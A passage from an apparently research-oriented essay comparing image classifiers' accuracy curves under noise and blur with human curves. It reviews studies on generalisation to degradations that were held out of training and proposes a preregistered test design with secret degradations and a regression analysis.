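| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Eight kinds of image, without uniform noise | 95.5 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| Eight kinds of image, without salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| People, for comparison | 88.5 | 45.6 | not tested |

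The network trained on uniform noise was far more accurate than people in that noise but performed at chance in salt-and-pepper noise. Training on many degradations improved accuracy on all of those included, but accuracy on the noise left out stayed between 11% and 14%, even though both networks trained this way had trained on the other kind of noise.

Geirhos and colleagues had no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise and relied on an informal impression that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. Shen and colleagues later supported this with data showing that people's curves were similar for uniform noise and impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise. The networks seem to have learned to remove one particular kind of noise, while people have a more general way of coping with noise.

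A developer could exploit this by taking a network that outperforms people in uniform noise and, presumably, weakening it until its curve there matched the human one. The network would still fail in salt-and-pepper noise. A little targeted training can also improve curve scores. Shen and colleagues needed only about 12,000 photographs to raise ResNet-50's HMRI.

### Newer evidence on untested degradations

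The 2018 networks may be an extreme case because they were trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet. In later work, training on blur helped other networks handle pixel noise, and Parde and colleagues found that it improved robustness more broadly than training on noise did. Two studies from 2025 also report gains on degradations absent from the training images, though neither compares those gains with human scores.

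Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that changed as a child's eyesight does. The images began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and improved over a simulated 25 years. As blur increased, the resulting network's accuracy roughly followed that of 20 people, while an ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers then tested both networks on 16 other degradations. At high severities, the new network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate under poor image quality, such as heavy compression.

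The same study also trained networks on each part of the simulated development separately. Sharpening eyesight alone helped mainly with blur and JPEG compression, and did little for noise or weather. Contrast development accounted for most of the wider improvement. Better tolerance of blur can therefore come without better tolerance of noise. So although the wider improvement seems to support the idea that a match on one degradation carries over to others, a human-like blur curve is not enough to predict how a network will do in noise.

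*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. A training scheme based on visual development made a small network more accurate under most corruptions, including several kinds of noise and weather that it had never trained on. But the scheme did worse than ordinary training when brightness or contrast changed. The researchers point out that people adapt to dim light through a separate mechanism, which their scheme does not imitate.

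Large models trained on web images also differ from people in ways that depend on the degradation. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the average person on vertical lines but far more accurate on geometric shapes, so the results for lines alone would not have predicted those for shapes.

A fair test has to include degradations absent from the model's training images. Otherwise the curve partly measures how closely the training images resemble the test images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that training on ImageNet-C can make a network overfit to particular corruptions, and that researchers have built a set of ten new corruptions.

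Holding out a degradation makes for a better test only if it differs enough from those used in training. *BIRD* (2025), which studies how to pass robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on 15 corruptions and tests the second on four others. Those four include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are similar to the Gaussian noise and defocus blur used in training. Success would show that robustness extends to similar corruptions, which the 2018 networks failed to achieve, but it would be little evidence of robustness to an entirely new kind of damage.

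### What a curve match adds to matching accuracy

On the degradations actually tested, a curve match is the stricter test. Let ψₘ be the model's curve and ψₕ the human one, on an axis from 0 to 1. Then

$$\int_0^1 |\psi_m(x)-\psi_h(x)|\,dx \;\ge\; \left|\int_0^1 \psi_m(x)\,dx-\int_0^1 \psi_h(x)\,dx\right|$$

The left side is the total area between the curves, and the right side is the gap in average accuracy. If the area is below 0.05, the accuracy gap must be below 0.05 too. But an accuracy gap below 0.05 doesn't guarantee an area below 0.05, and Model R in the discussion of scoring is a counterexample.

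This proves that curves contain more information about the tested degradations, but not that a model with a small area will resemble people on new ones. In the 2018 results, for example, a close match in uniform noise would not have helped anyone predict the collapse in salt-and-pepper noise. An accuracy score on a degradation that wasn't in the model's training data may be a better guide to its general robustness than a perfect curve match on one that was.

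### A test design that meets the objections

Researchers should state the purpose of the test before collecting any data, because it determines whether the score should be one-sided or two-sided. They should also fix the margin, the threshold criterion, the rule for combining classes and the treatment of refusals in advance, because choosing these afterwards can turn a failure into a match.

The photographs should be new, so that no model has trained on them, and the researchers should select them without using people's or models' answers. People and models should receive the same images at the same levels of degradation, from clean to unrecognisable. The researchers can then compare errors on individual images as well as curves.

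Six degradations would be a reasonable start. The researchers could announce three, such as Gaussian blur, pixel noise and stickers, and keep the other three secret until the developers finish training. One secret degradation should closely resemble an announced one, as salt-and-pepper noise resembles pixel noise. At least one should be newly invented, because the web images used to train models probably include most of the standard ones. Once the results are public, developers can train on all six, so the next round will need new ones.

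Shen and colleagues suggest a quick way to check which degradations look alike to people. Participants see pairs of degraded images and say whether both have the same kind of damage. If they do no better than chance, the two kinds look alike. The check took about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for the full experiments. It can miss degradations that look different but are equally hard to see through, so it is better for choosing which degradations to test than for replacing human curves.

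At the usual 1,280 trials per degradation, one person would complete 7,680 trials in about 4.7 hours. Repeating a quarter of them on another day would bring the total to 9,600 trials and 5.9 hours. The repeats would give an estimate of internal noise and help separate slips from consistent mistakes. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike programs, get tired, so the sessions should be short. A separate group should see the images for longer and without a mask, to show how much the human curve depends on brief viewing.

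The number of participants matters as much as the number of trials. Suppose people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.04 on the SSNR scale, and the margin is 0.04 in either direction. With five people, the 90% confidence interval for the human average extends about 0.038 each way, so a model could pass only if its threshold were within 0.002 of that average. With 20 people, the interval extends about 0.015 each way, so the model's threshold could be up to about 0.025 from the average. This ignores the uncertainty in the model's own threshold, which a large set of images can make small.

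Requiring a match on every degradation also makes the test harder to pass. If a human-like model has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. The experiment should therefore be large enough to raise such a model's chance of passing each test well above 90%, and the report should give the result for each degradation separately.

The same design could test whether curve matches are worth the trouble, provided that it includes many models. For each model, let *D* be the average area between its curves and the human ones on the announced degradations, and let *G* be the average gap in accuracy. Let *D*\* be the area on the secret degradations. A simple regression would be

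$$D^{*} = a + b\,D + c\,G + \text{error}$$

If *b* is clearly positive, a close curve match predicts human-like behaviour on new degradations better than an accuracy match alone. If *b* is near zero, the curves describe the tested degradations more fully than accuracy does, but predict behaviour on new ones no better. Models from the same family should count as a group, because counting near-copies as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

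Researchers could try this now on older data. The 2018 collection includes human answers and networks trained on one degradation or several. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* still use these human data and compare networks with different training. The analysis would have to treat the degradations in each network's training images as announced and the rest as secret.
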